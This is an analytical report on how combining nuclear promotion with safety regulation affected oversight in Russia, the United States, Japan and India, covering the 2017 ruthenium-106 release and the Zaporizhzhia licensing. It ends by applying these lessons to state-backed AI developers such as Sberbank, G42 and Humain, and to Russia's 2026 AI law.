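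The chemistry of the filter samples helps narrow down the source, which wind reconstructions cannot trace to a particular factory. The filters held ruthenium but no unusual amounts of other radioactive elements, whereas a damaged reactor would have released a mixture. A reprocessing plant can release ruthenium alone because, when acid dissolves the fuel, part of the ruthenium turns into a gas and most other elements stay in the liquid.

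Some filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of only 39 days. Masson and colleagues calculated from the ratio of the two isotopes that the fuel had left its reactor less than two years earlier. Western plants generally wait at least four years before reprocessing fuel, since newer fuel is much more radioactive and harder to handle.

Mayak had a possible reason to use such fuel. Physicists at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy had ordered a small, very powerful cerium-144 source for a neutrino experiment, and Mayak was the only potential supplier they had identified. Cerium-144 decays quickly, so fresher fuel would yield a stronger source. Mayak cancelled the order soon after the release. Masson and colleagues estimated that the lost ruthenium would amount to between 7 and 10 per cent of the ruthenium in the fuel needed for the order. This evidence is circumstantial,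 and Rosatom denies the link. It said that Mayak's work on the cerium project between August and November 2017 involved only a concentrate with barely detectable traces of ruthenium-106.

*Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) later reported measurements of the stable isotopes of ruthenium on an air filter from Vienna. The proportions matched spent fuel that had completed its normal life in a VVER, the Russian type of pressurised water reactor, but not fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from the VVER-440, one of the smaller models.

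This result also matters for jurisdiction. If the ruthenium came from civil fuel at Mayak, Rostekhnadzor was responsible for investigating the accident, and the exemption for weapons work does not excuse the regulator's failure to find it.

The case for Mayak as the source is weakest close to the plant. Most of the highest official fallout readings came from within 20 kilometres of Mayak, but they were modest, and nuclear sites have more monitors around them than ordinary towns. In December 2017 the French group CRIIRAD took soil from eight places, none closer than about 16 kilometres, and found a raised level in only one. Masson and colleagues concede that one might expect more from a major release. They suggest that sampling was too sparse and that nobody understands well how gaseous ruthenium settles. They call Mayak "a likely candidate", which fairly describes the evidence.

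ENSREG, the joint group of European regulators, was a little more cautious. It accepted that the release most plausibly happened between the Volga and the Urals but thought the data could not pinpoint the location, according to its 2017 page on the release.

### Who cleared Mayak

On 7 October 2017 the IAEA asked 43 European member states whether they knew of a source, and none declared one. Mayak said on 19 October that its ruthenium emissions were under 0.5 per cent of the permitted limit (UrBC's *Mayak*, 2017). In late November the Russian weather service, Roshydromet, published measurements that made Mayak's claim harder to accept. Ruthenium levels at Argayash, about 20 miles from Mayak, had been 986 times those of the month before in late September. Russians living near the plant learned this some eight weeks after the event.

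Rosatom replied on 22 November that the ruthenium had not come from any of its facilities. On the same day Rostekhnadzor announced that it had checked Mayak and found no breaches, according to TASS's *Russian watchdog finds no excess radiation levels at nuclear facility in Urals* (2017). The regulator said that radioactivity in the air at and around the plant had stayed within limits from August to October.

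Rostekhnadzor's inspectors arrived in November, too late to measure the air in September, so they must have relied on earlier readings. Rosatom does the monitoring around its own sites. The regulator could have compared Rosatom's readings with Roshydromet's or checked the plant's logs for an interrupted process, but its public conclusion does not make clear whether it did either.

Rosatom presented the findings of a second inquiry on 8 December. The panel found no ruthenium-106 in samples from Mayak and no violations in its radiation monitoring (TASS, 2017). Vyacheslav Usoltsev of Rosatom's own safety inspectorate told journalists that the monitoring system would have detected any release (Associated Press, 2017). However, according to Michigan Public (2017), finding the source of the ruthenium was outside the panel's scope.

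The panel made several arguments in Mayak's favour, of uneven quality:

- It suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere. Masson and colleagues found less ruthenium at mountain stations than at low ones, the opposite of what a satellite would leave. Space organisations also reported none missing, and ruthenium-103 would not have lasted long in orbit.
- It argued that a reprocessing plant does not produce "pure" ruthenium. The gas that forms when fuel dissolves is an answer to this.
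- It said that nobody had detected ruthenium across 2,000 kilometres between the Urals and Russia's western border. But Rosatom itself published a statement that stations in Tatarstan and Volgograd, which lie in that area, had recorded raised levels.

Rosatom also pointed to high readings in Romania, some 3,000 kilometres from Mayak. Romanian stations changed their filters every few hours, so they recorded the cloud at its densest, while weekly filters elsewhere averaged it with days of clean air. When Masson and colleagues adjusted for this, Romania's readings were no longer unusually high.

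Rosatom had two stronger arguments. A laboratory tested 250 Mayak employees and found no trace of the isotope. Rosatom also said in a 2019 reply, printed in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, that a leak of 250 terabecquerels would have set off alarms and forced an evacuation. A gas that left through a chimney might have missed most of the workers, but instruments on the site should still have detected it. Outsiders would need the original instrument records to settle the question.

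Mayak's position was less absolute than the headlines suggested. Associated Press' *Russian nuclear plant says it emits leaked nuclear isotope* (2017) reported that, five days after the panel's press conference, a plant official acknowledged that its work produced the isotope, though in amounts far below the limit.

### The international commission

In December 2017, the Nuclear Safety Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences (IBRAE) set up a commission with members from Russia and six other European countries. The commission offered the best chance of an agreed answer. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Rosatom had promised to provide "all necessary assistance" and publish the results.

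At its first meeting, on 31 January 2018, the commission ruled out a medical source and agreed that the ruthenium came from fresh spent fuel. IBRAE's *Meeting of the International Independent Scientific Commission for investigation of Ru-106 case* (2018) reports that there were too many uncertainties for the commission to locate the release. The commission also noted Rostekhnadzor's finding that Mayak and a research centre at Dimitrovgrad had worked normally from August to November. According to IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018), the French radiation safety institute told the meeting that an accident at Mayak was one possible explanation.

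The commission did not identify the source of the ruthenium-106 at its second meeting, in April (Dalton, 2018, in *Commission Has Failed To Pinpoint Source Of Ru-106 Leak, Says Sweden's SSM*). ENSREG had asked the Russian regulator whether foreign specialists could take measurements on site, but received no positive answer. In July 2018, ENSREG was still waiting for IBRAE to answer technical questions from four of the European members.

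Rosatom later overstated this commission's conclusions. In 2019 it said that the international inquiry had judged an accidental release to be "inconsistent with the established facts". The commission had said only that it lacked the data to confirm any explanation. Rosatom also said that the inquiry's experts had inspected Mayak in 2017, although the commission did not meet until 2018. Rosatom may have confused the commission with its own panel.

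Of the three events, the ruthenium-106 case bears most directly on combined roles. Rosatom owned the suspected plant, Mayak, controlled its records, presented the findings that cleared it and spoke for Russia in public. Rosatom also sells reactors and fuel services, so it had good commercial reasons not to find an accident. Rostekhnadzor had no such commercial interest, yet it reached the same conclusion. Either Mayak was not the source, or the regulator's formal separation from Rosatom did not help because it could not or would not gather its own evidence.

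Secrecy also contributed. Mayak is in a closed city and does weapons work, and foreign correspondents who wanted to visit in December 2017 faced a wait of up to two months for clearance. The state might have refused foreign measurements at such a site even if a separate company had run the civil plant.

### The explosion near Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea, killed five specialists from Rosatom's weapons institute at Sarov. The Defence Ministry initially reported two deaths and the explosion of a liquid-fuelled rocket engine, and said radiation was normal. The administration of Severodvinsk, the nearest city, reported a brief rise in radiation and then removed the notice from its website.

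Rosatom confirmed on 10 August that five of its employees had died. It said they had been working on an "isotope power source" for a rocket engine. Three days later Roshydromet reported that radiation in Severodvinsk had briefly reached four to 16 times the normal level. At the end of the month it identified the isotopes it had found as short-lived forms of strontium, barium and lanthanum.

These isotopes did not fit Rosatom's description well, because short-lived fission products come from a recent chain reaction, while an ordinary isotope power source makes heat from the slow decay of material prepared long before. Many foreign specialists concluded that a small reactor had been involved. In October an American diplomat, Thomas DiNanno, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. Russian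 officials did not confirm this.

Doctors in Arkhangelsk who treated the injured told journalists that nobody had warned them their patients were contaminated. In the days after the explosion, several Russian stations in the international network that monitors for nuclear tests stopped sending data.

Rostekhnadzor had no evident part in the Nyonoksa case. Because of the defence exemption in Law 170-FZ, it had no power to license the experiment or investigate the accident. The public radiation figures came from the weather service. A state commission examined the accident, but the government has not published a full report of its findings.

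Nyonoksa is therefore mainly a case of military secrecy. A firmer split between Rosatom's civil business and its regulator would have changed nothing at the test range, because the civil regulator had lost its oversight role there in 1995. Rosatom's combined roles matter more narrowly, because it licenses industry's defence work with nuclear materials and so may have judged the safety of the work in which its own employees died. The exact licensing arrangements for the test are not public.

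### How Russia took over Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. That October Putin ordered the government to take it into federal ownership. A Russian state enterprise now owns the site, and the operator is a company that Rosenergoatom founded for the purpose, according to Interfax's *Запорожская АЭС получила лицензию на эксплуатацию энергоблока №2* (2026) (Zaporizhzhia station receives a licence to operate Unit 2). The station's six reactors have produced no electricity since 11 September 2022. All are in cold shutdown, but their fuel still needs cooling.

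Bellona (2026) reports that by December 2025 Rosatom had reorganised the station to match the standard structure of a Russian plant, and all staff had been certified under Russian rules. About 3,000 former employees had signed contracts with Rosatom, and several hundred specialists had come from Russian stations. Bellona's adviser Alexander Nikitin doubted that this had solved the staffing problem, saying that competence and reliability matter more than numbers.

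The licences followed in quick succession:

| Date | Licence | Term |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Dry store for spent fuel | 25 years |
| 23 December 2025 | Unit 1 | 10 years |
| 18 February 2026 | Unit 2 | 10 years |

Rostekhnadzor handed over the licence for Unit 1 at a ceremony on its own premises, which Likhachev and the heads of Rosenergoatom and the operating company attended. It handed over the Unit 2 licence at the headquarters of Rosatom, the applicant's owner. In doing so, the regulator treated the licence as a shared achievement, and it would have found it awkward to refuse. The ceremonies do not show how carefully engineers had read the safety analysis.

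In its announcements, the station gave the licences a political purpose. It described the Unit 2 licence as a planned step in bringing the plant under Russian law, and said the documents fixed the plant's legal status as part of Russia's nuclear industry. Ukraine, Russia and the United States were then discussing who should control the plant under a peace agreement. If Rostekhnadzor had found Unit 1 unfit, the finding would have undermined a claim the president had made in person.

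### What the licences covered

The safety questions were serious. According to RBC's *Ростехнадзор выдал ЗАЭС лицензию на эксплуатацию энергоблока №1* (Rostekhnadzor issues the Zaporizhzhia station a licence to operate Unit 1), the plant called that licence a key step towards running its units beyond their design life. Such an extension requires a close study of ageing equipment at any old reactor. Zaporizhzhia's reactors had also stood idle in a war zone for more than three years, and Rosatom had planned major repairs for 2026, after the first two operating licences.

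The power supply was also unreliable. In December 2025, the station twice lost all outside electricity, once for half an hour and once for more than two hours, and had to cool its fuel with power from diesel generators. Russia and Ukraine blame each other for attacks around the plant. On 5 December, IAEA staff watched a generator test in which flames a few metres high came out of the exhaust. Soot had built up during long use in the autumn. The IAEA team later inspected the building and saw no safety problem.

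In January 2026 Rostekhnadzor inspectors observed a test of a diesel generator and found no faults that affected safety, TASS reported, citing the station's press office. The check was part of an annual inspection plan, so the regulator does at least send people to the site, but the public heard the result from the plant being inspected.

Ukraine also doubts that Rosatom can properly maintain equipment essential to safety. It says the reactors' control and protection systems are all Ukrainian-made. Bellona found the accuracy of this claim hard to assess, but an operator cut off from the manufacturer may struggle to get spare parts and technical help. Rostekhnadzor's licences imply that it considers the equipment sound.

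In November 2025, Russian and IAEA officials met in Kaliningrad to discuss the plant's safety. Likhachev led the Russian delegation, which included Rostekhnadzor's chairman, Alexander Trembitsky, according to Rostechnadzor's *The consultations of the delegations of Russia and IAEA* (2025). Trembitsky gave the regulator's view of the plant and reported on inspections and licensing. The head of the applicant's parent corporation therefore led the delegation in which the regulator spoke about the applicant, weeks before the regulator issued the first operating licence.

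The war explains most of what is abnormal at Zaporizhzhia, since no regulator can stop attacks on power lines and any occupying state would want its own officials to approve its control. The Kaliningrad delegation and the ceremony at Rosatom are still evidence of combined roles, because even in wartime Russia could have sent Trembitsky to speak separately for the regulator.

### Ukraine's objection and the IAEA's position

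Ukraine considers the licences invalid. In a statement to IAEA member states, it argued that armed occupation gives Russia no legal grounds to change the status of nuclear installations or apply its own law to them. It also warned that a state's attempt to regulate a plant it had seized from another would damage the international system of nuclear safety and safeguards, the checks that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons.

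In September 2022 the IAEA's governing board called on Russia to let Ukraine's authorities regain full control of the Zaporizhzhia plant. The agency has kept staff there since that month, and they observe repairs, tests and power cuts and report on them publicly. In December 2025 the IAEA arranged a local ceasefire so workers could repair a damaged power line. It cannot enforce the board's demand or cancel a Russian licence.

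IAEA staff also need Russia's permission to move around the site, which gives the agency a reason to be tactful. On the sidelines of the Kaliningrad talks with Russia over the occupied plant, Trembitsky and Karine Herviou, the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, prepared the 2026 review of Rostekhnadzor. Rostekhnadzor was licensing the plant at the time.

According to RIA Novosti (2026), Likhachev said at the ceremony for Unit 2 that Rosatom aimed to prepare every unit to generate electricity again. Rosatom had already applied for a licence for Unit 6 and planned to do the same for Units 3, 4 and 5 by the end of 2026.

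## Nuclear promotion and safety in the United States, Japan and India

Russia's record alone cannot show whether oversight gets worse when the same body promotes nuclear power and judges its safety, because secrecy and war have also weakened oversight there. Three other countries have tried related arrangements. The United States gave both jobs to one agency until January 1975. Japan kept its safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until 2012. India's regulator, set up in 1983, answers to a commission whose chairman also runs the atomic energy department.

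### The American commission with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law opened nuclear power to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage the industry and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later took over the safety work. The NRC's *Our History* describes the difficulty of protecting the public without "excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry". Unlike Rosatom, which depends partly on reactor sales for its income, the AEC did not rely on such sales, so it had a weaker financial motive to be lenient.

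A dispute over emergency cooling did much to discredit the arrangement. If a main pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the water escapes as steam. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and without water the core would melt. The emergency core cooling system pumps in replacement water. Nobody had tested such a system in a full-size reactor after a real break, so designers relied on computer models and small experiments.

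In 1970 and 1971 engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho simulated a break in a small, electrically heated reactor model, and most of the emergency water ran out through the break before it reached the core. The model differed too much from a real reactor to prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail, but the results gave reason to doubt the calculations. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria, under which the metal tubes around the fuel could not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C) in a calculated accident. It then held a public hearing on whether the criteria were strict enough.

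The hearing ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, with about six months of sessions. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group from the Boston area, led the questioning for the environmental organisations. Daniel Ford, one of its leaders, was still in his twenties. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* records that he testified in August 1972 that he had found it "personally astonishing" how many people at the hearing held views far from the AEC's official position.

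The AEC's outside safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had been reluctant to air their views this way. They asked the AEC's chairman in a letter two weeks before the hearing (*ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, 1972) that their advice reach the public only in written consensus reports. The request had some merit, because advisers may speak more freely in private. But a consensus report can hide the fact that a few members think a cooling system might fail.

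The AEC's two jobs also affected its research. Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, also controlled the money for safety research. He gave priority to the breeder, a new type of reactor that the AEC wanted to build, over cooling experiments that the regulatory staff wanted. In 1973 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from him.

The critics won a modest tightening of the final rule, which in December 1973 lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C) and made the required calculations stricter. They failed to make the AEC close twenty plants or reduce their power. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), a federal appeals court held that the AEC's refusal was neither arbitrary nor contrary to its own regulations. In tests from late 1978 onward at a small reactor in Idaho, the fuel stayed cooler than the models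 had predicted.

The AEC may therefore have been right about the equipment, but outsiders could not tell whether its confidence came from engineering or from its duty to help the industry grow.

### What the split of 1974 changed

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. In January 1975 the NRC took over civil licensing and safety, while another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over reactor development and weapons. The hearings were only one reason for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, the government also wanted an agency to research every kind of energy, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious base for it.

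The act gave the NRC five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and its own research office. The regulator could now commission experiments without asking a reactor developer for money. But most of its staff came from the regulatory side of the AEC and brought their rules and habits with them.

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island station in Pennsylvania. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half of one reactor's core melted. In *Three Mile Island*, the NRC's historian, J. Samuel Walker, calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear power regulation.

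In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio, and the operators made a mistake similar to the one later made at Three Mile Island, but without damaging the core. Neither the NRC nor the reactor's manufacturer made sure that other stations learned from this warning. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced some of the NRC's work. The separation of regulation from promotion may therefore have been incomplete in practice, although a regulator with no promotional attitude can also overlook such a warning.

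Separation from the industry has not protected the NRC from White House intervention either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. IAEA reviewers had advised Russia in 2009 to remove such time limits. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause.

### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

In Japan, private companies ran the nuclear power stations. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated them from inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, was supposed to check NISA's work. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO)'s Fukushima Daiichi station, and three reactors melted down.

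Parliament set up its own inquiry, whose ten members included a seismologist, two lawyers, a journalist and a local resident. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, they held 900 hours of hearings and found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the summary of the National Diet of Japan's inquiry, supports this with specific decisions. NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity, but NISA let TEPCO delay acting on this. The regulators had also told operators that they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO opposed new rules because they might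 interrupt its plants' operation and weaken its position in lawsuits.

The inquiry thought that NISA's place in the industry ministry had made matters worse, but did not treat it as the whole explanation. It blamed both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry but still went along with TEPCO. Mother Jones' *Fukushima a “Manmade” Nuclear Betrayal* (2012) quotes the inquiry as finding that the two bodies either deliberately postponed safety measures or made decisions according to their "organization's self interest".

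TEPCO itself was a large part of the problem. Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) quotes the parliamentary inquiry on the company's "manipulative management culture" and its great influence over the regulators. Another utility under the same regulators had built its Onagawa station on higher ground, and the reactors there shut down safely even though the station was closer to the earthquake's epicentre.

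### The reform of 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the environment ministry, but its five commissioners decide safety questions themselves. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. The law restricted the return of staff to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the authority absorbed the technical organisation that had supported NISA.

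In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let the second reactor at the Tsuruga station restart, because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first formal rejection under the new safety standards, and it left the owner unable to operate a large reactor. The decision is better evidence of the authority's independence than anything in its founding law. However, a 2023 law let the industry ministry, which promotes nuclear power, decide how long reactors may operate. The authority still checks whether ageing reactors are safe, but the ministry has regained some influence.

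### What India's auditor found

India's Atomic Energy Regulatory Board (AERB) is the clearest case of a regulator subordinate to the people it regulates. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, examined the board in *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012). The government had set up the board in 1983 under a clause of the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 that lets the government delegate powers to subordinate officials. Parliament had never passed a law creating the board, so the board had no independent powers.

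The board's chairman reported to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who was also secretary of the Department of Atomic Energy. The department generates nuclear power through a state company, so it was one of the bodies the board inspected. The department also controlled the board's budget and had written all five sets of nuclear and radiation safety rules that the auditor examined. The board's chairman was appointed for three years "or until further orders", so the government could remove him at any time.

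The board could not set or impose fines. The maximum fine for breaking the rules was 500 rupees, then worth about $9. Gosatomnadzor's fines had been hardly more of a deterrent. According to Down To Earth's *Atomic regulatory body ineffective, says CAG*, the board reviewed reports of emergency exercises at nuclear sites but did not attend them, although it was free to.

The Indian government already knew of these problems. A committee had recommended in 1981 that the board be given a legal basis, and another had called for changes to the act in 1997. The cabinet's security committee approved an amendment in 2002. The department and the law ministry then exchanged drafts for five years, until the final note to the cabinet was withdrawn in September 2007. Pakistan had given its own regulator a legal basis in 2001.

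### The department's reply and the auditor's critics

The Department of Atomic Energy replied that the board's chairman had the full financial powers of a head of department. It said the board always took part in drafting safety rules, and blamed the delays on unforeseen developments. It added that a bill to create a statutory regulator had been before parliament since September 2011. The auditor was not persuaded, because the chairman still ranked below the department's secretary in financial matters and had no power to make rules.

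K. S. Parthasarathy, the board's former secretary, who interviewed Vishnevsky in 1999, thought the auditor lacked the technical knowledge for the job. But he agreed in *CAGs Proliferation of Nuclear Errors* (2012) that weak control of medical X-ray units needed urgent correction. *CAG Appraisal of AERB* (Centre for Air Power Studies, 2012) objected to judging a regulator by "counting and accounting" and argued that the board was only one part of India's system of nuclear regulation.

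These objections to the audit are partly fair, since counting inspections does not show whether a reactor is safe, but they are weaker against its main findings. An auditor does not need to understand reactors to see that the board's chairman reports to the head of an organisation the board inspects. However, the legal findings do not show that the board had approved an unsafe plant.

### The law of 2025

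The 2011 bill lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2014. In December 2025 parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaces the 1962 act and allows private companies to enter the nuclear power industry. It also gives the AERB a basis in law. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025* (2025), the board will have a chairperson, one other full-time member and up to seven part-time members. The central government appoints them all on the recommendation of a selection committee, so whoever chooses the committee has considerable influence over the board's membership.

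The government can bring different parts of the act into force on different dates, according to Chambers and Partners' *Nuclear Energy Act*. On 14 August 2026 the Department of Atomic Energy published draft rules and regulations and gave the public three weeks to comment, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). Under the draft, one licence would cover building, owning, operating and decommissioning a reactor. A foreign design would need approval from its home country's regulator and would have to be in operation somewhere already.

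The new legal status removes the auditor's simplest objection, but the department that promotes nuclear power still runs the consultation on the rules. Financial Express' *From 8.78 GW to 100 GW* (2026) puts current capacity at 8.78 gigawatts and the department's target for 2047 at 100, more than eleven times as much. Once private companies build reactors, they will compete with the department's own power company, which will give them a new reason to want a regulator outside the department's control.

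### Four countries compared

| | Russia | United States | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Federal service under the government, but Rosatom keeps some safety functions | Separate commission since 1975 | Separate commission since 2012 | Subordinate body since 1983, with a basis in law under the 2025 act |
| Control of budget | Government, with applicants paying for expert reviews | Congress, which recovers most of the cost from licence holders | Government and parliament | Atomic energy department, at the time of the 2012 audit |
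| Expertise | Own technical centre, but low pay | Own research office, which also uses Energy Department laboratories | Own staff, with the technical support body merged in | Own staff, outside support organisations and retired experts |
| Military work | Outside civil oversight | Outside civil oversight | No nuclear weapons | Weapons work outside the board's oversight |
| Openness | Licences announced, but little evidence published after the ruthenium release | Public hearings and extensive published records | Commission meetings open to the public | Critical public audit, but wide legal powers of secrecy |

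Military work weakens the comparison, because the United States separated promotion from safety regulation only for civil nuclear power. The Department of Energy inherited the weapons plants and largely oversaw their safety itself. In 1988 Congress added an outside safety board, which can make recommendations but cannot license or close a plant. In 2000 India removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which does weapons work, from its regulator's oversight. Russia's exemption for weapons plants is therefore common among nuclear powers, but Russian law goes further by letting Rosatom license other organisations' defence work.

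Nuclear regulators everywhere find it hard to keep their expertise separate from that of the industry's promoters. The NRC commissions research from laboratories that belong to the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that the AERB drew on technical support organisations, universities and retired experts as well as its own staff. Such help need not bias a decision if the regulator's own engineers question it, but Rostekhnadzor's engineers did not appear to do so in 2009.

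The American hearing made disagreement among the AEC's own specialists public while the agency was still responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. India's auditor could publish the department's replies alongside its own criticism. Russia allowed no comparable scrutiny in the ruthenium case.

### Why accidents are a poor test

The number of severe accidents in a country does not consistently match how separate its regulator is. The United States had a severe accident after it separated promotion from regulation, while India, whose regulator is the least separate of the four, has had none. India's worst event at a nuclear power station was a turbine fire at Narora in 1993, which cut off the station's electricity for hours but did not melt any fuel.

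India's record is weak evidence because severe accidents are so rare. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as one accident each, the average is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. India has about 600 reactor-years of experience, so the expected number of accidents at that rate is 0.09. Even if its reactors were five times as dangerous as the average, the chance of no accident would still have been about 64 per cent.

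Decisions that regulators made before an accident are more useful evidence. The AEC let its reactor developers control safety research, and NISA let TEPCO postpone protection against a tsunami. India's government left the board under the atomic energy department for decades after its own committee advised otherwise. In each case a promotional body had some control over the regulator's money, rules or superiors, and in the first two the regulator was slow to press an awkward safety question. These cases support the view that combining promotion and regulation makes such delays more likely, but they do not show by how much.

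Reforms are also hard to judge by comparing the years before and after. Governments usually separate promotion from regulation after the public has lost trust in the existing arrangement, and other things change at the same time. After Three Mile Island, for example, American utilities set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants and improve training. Japan changed its regulator when most of its reactors were shut down, so the new regulator's refusal to let one restart at Tsuruga did not reduce the electricity supply. A Russian regulator that refused to extend the life of a working reactor at Leningrad would face much more pressure.

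TEPCO, unlike Rosatom, was a private company, yet it still captured its regulator, so privatizing Rosatom's commercial business would not necessarily make Rostekhnadzor stronger. The AEC had weapons and promotional duties but did not export power stations on state credit. India's Department of Atomic Energy is closer to Rosatom because it develops reactors and owns a company that runs them, although it has no comparable export business.

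India may offer a better test in the next few years. If the AERB gains its new legal status while the same department runs most of the same reactors, outsiders could compare the AERB's refusals, penalties and published findings before and after the change. However, private companies are due to enter the industry under the same law, and a regulator may find it easier to refuse a newcomer than the department that used to control its budget.

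## What Rosatom suggests for state AI champions

A state AI champion is a company or public body that a government owns, controls or favours as its main vehicle for developing AI. The Russian problem can arise even without state ownership. If ministers have based their AI policy on one developer, a bad test result for that developer is also bad for them.

Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy head of the Russian bank Sberbank, says in Reuters' *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (2025) that "AI is like a nuclear project", and describes countries with their own large language models as a new "nuclear club". He was talking about national power, but the comparison also raises the question of who checks the product.

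### Sberbank

Sberbank makes GigaChat, a Russian rival to ChatGPT that it launched in 2023. The Finance Ministry owns half of the bank, according to Gateway House's *The Kremlin*. In December 2025 Interfax (2025) quoted a Sberbank executive as saying the bank would invest about 600 billion roubles over three years, with significantly more investment in generative AI.

Unlike Rosatom, Sberbank is an ordinary company with private shareholders and a strong domestic rival, the technology company Yandex. RBC cited an estimate that Yandex earned 500 billion roubles from AI in 2025 and Sberbank earned 400 billion.

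Sberbank has a large part in national policy. Its chief executive, German Gref, sits on the presidential AI commission that Putin created in February 2026, alongside the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service. According to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister, and his ex-bodyguard* (2026), the commission coordinates the bodies that develop AI and analyses its "key risks and threats". Its members are therefore responsible for both speeding up AI development and identifying its dangers.

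The Ministry of Digital Development drafted Russia's first AI law, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026. The law covers models with at least a billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and creates two privileged categories for models under Russian control. The developer of a "sovereign" model must be able to reproduce the whole development process on its own, while a "national" model may include foreign components with an open licence. Both qualify for state support, and the government may reserve some uses for them.

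To qualify, a model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". According to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026), officials and companies were discussing a procedure that summer in which a laboratory would question the model, try to trick it into ignoring its restrictions and report to a government commission. The news site RTVI (2026) reported that the developer would test the model first and the ministry would make the final decision. The FSB and FSTEC, the agency for technical information security, would separately assess whether the model was safe for state systems.

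The published outline included no test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a power grid. Models that sought neither status would not need the check. By 30 November the ministry had published draft rules, TV Rain (2026) reported. Four days earlier Putin had said that Russia must itself control the safety of its models, according to RIA Novosti.

Sberbank does have one experienced regulator, the central bank, which supervises it as a bank. The central bank also owned a controlling stake in Sberbank until 2020, when the government bought the stake. The sale ended a conflict of interest and shows that Russia can separate ownership from supervision when it wants to. But the central bank has been gentle on AI. In *AI in finance* (2026), the Bank of Russia opted for "soft regulation", and its first guidance on AI security, *AI security in finance* (2026), consists of recommendations.

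### G42 and Humain

The Abu Dhabi company G42 has even closer ties to its government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. He also chairs the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy, and G42's chief executive was one of the council's first members. The state fund Mubadala owns shares in G42, as does Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. G42 tests its models under its own safety framework, which it published in February 2025.

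Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025. The Saudi Data and AI Authority writes the country's AI ethics principles and relies largely on developers to assess themselves. The authority originally developed ALLaM, the Arabic language model behind Humain's chatbot. Moving ALLaM to Humain separated the developer from the rule-writer, but the crown prince chairs both Humain and the authority's board.

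### Developers who help write the rules

Unlike Rosatom, Sberbank has no formal right to agree safety rules before they are approved, but it has several informal ways to influence AI regulation. Vedyakhin chairs the supervisory board of the AI Alliance, an industry body. The AI Alliance (2026) claims to have "played a key role in drafting the bill" and says the heads of its member companies lead working groups under the president. A Sberbank director, Andrey Neznamov, chairs the commission that implements Russia's AI ethics code, according to the Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council*. He and two colleagues at the bank also wrote *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, a journal article on how the country should regulate AI.

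The bill became less strict as it advanced. The spring draft would have required operators to test their systems for illegal uses and created a class of "trusted" models that federal bodies would check for security, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that the adopted version dropped trusted models and the detailed rules on who is liable for harm. Developers of sovereign and national models must still take security measures, set operating rules and keep technical documents, but they largely decide what these contain. They may also help write ethical rules and propose policy, according to the law firm Firm.One (2026).

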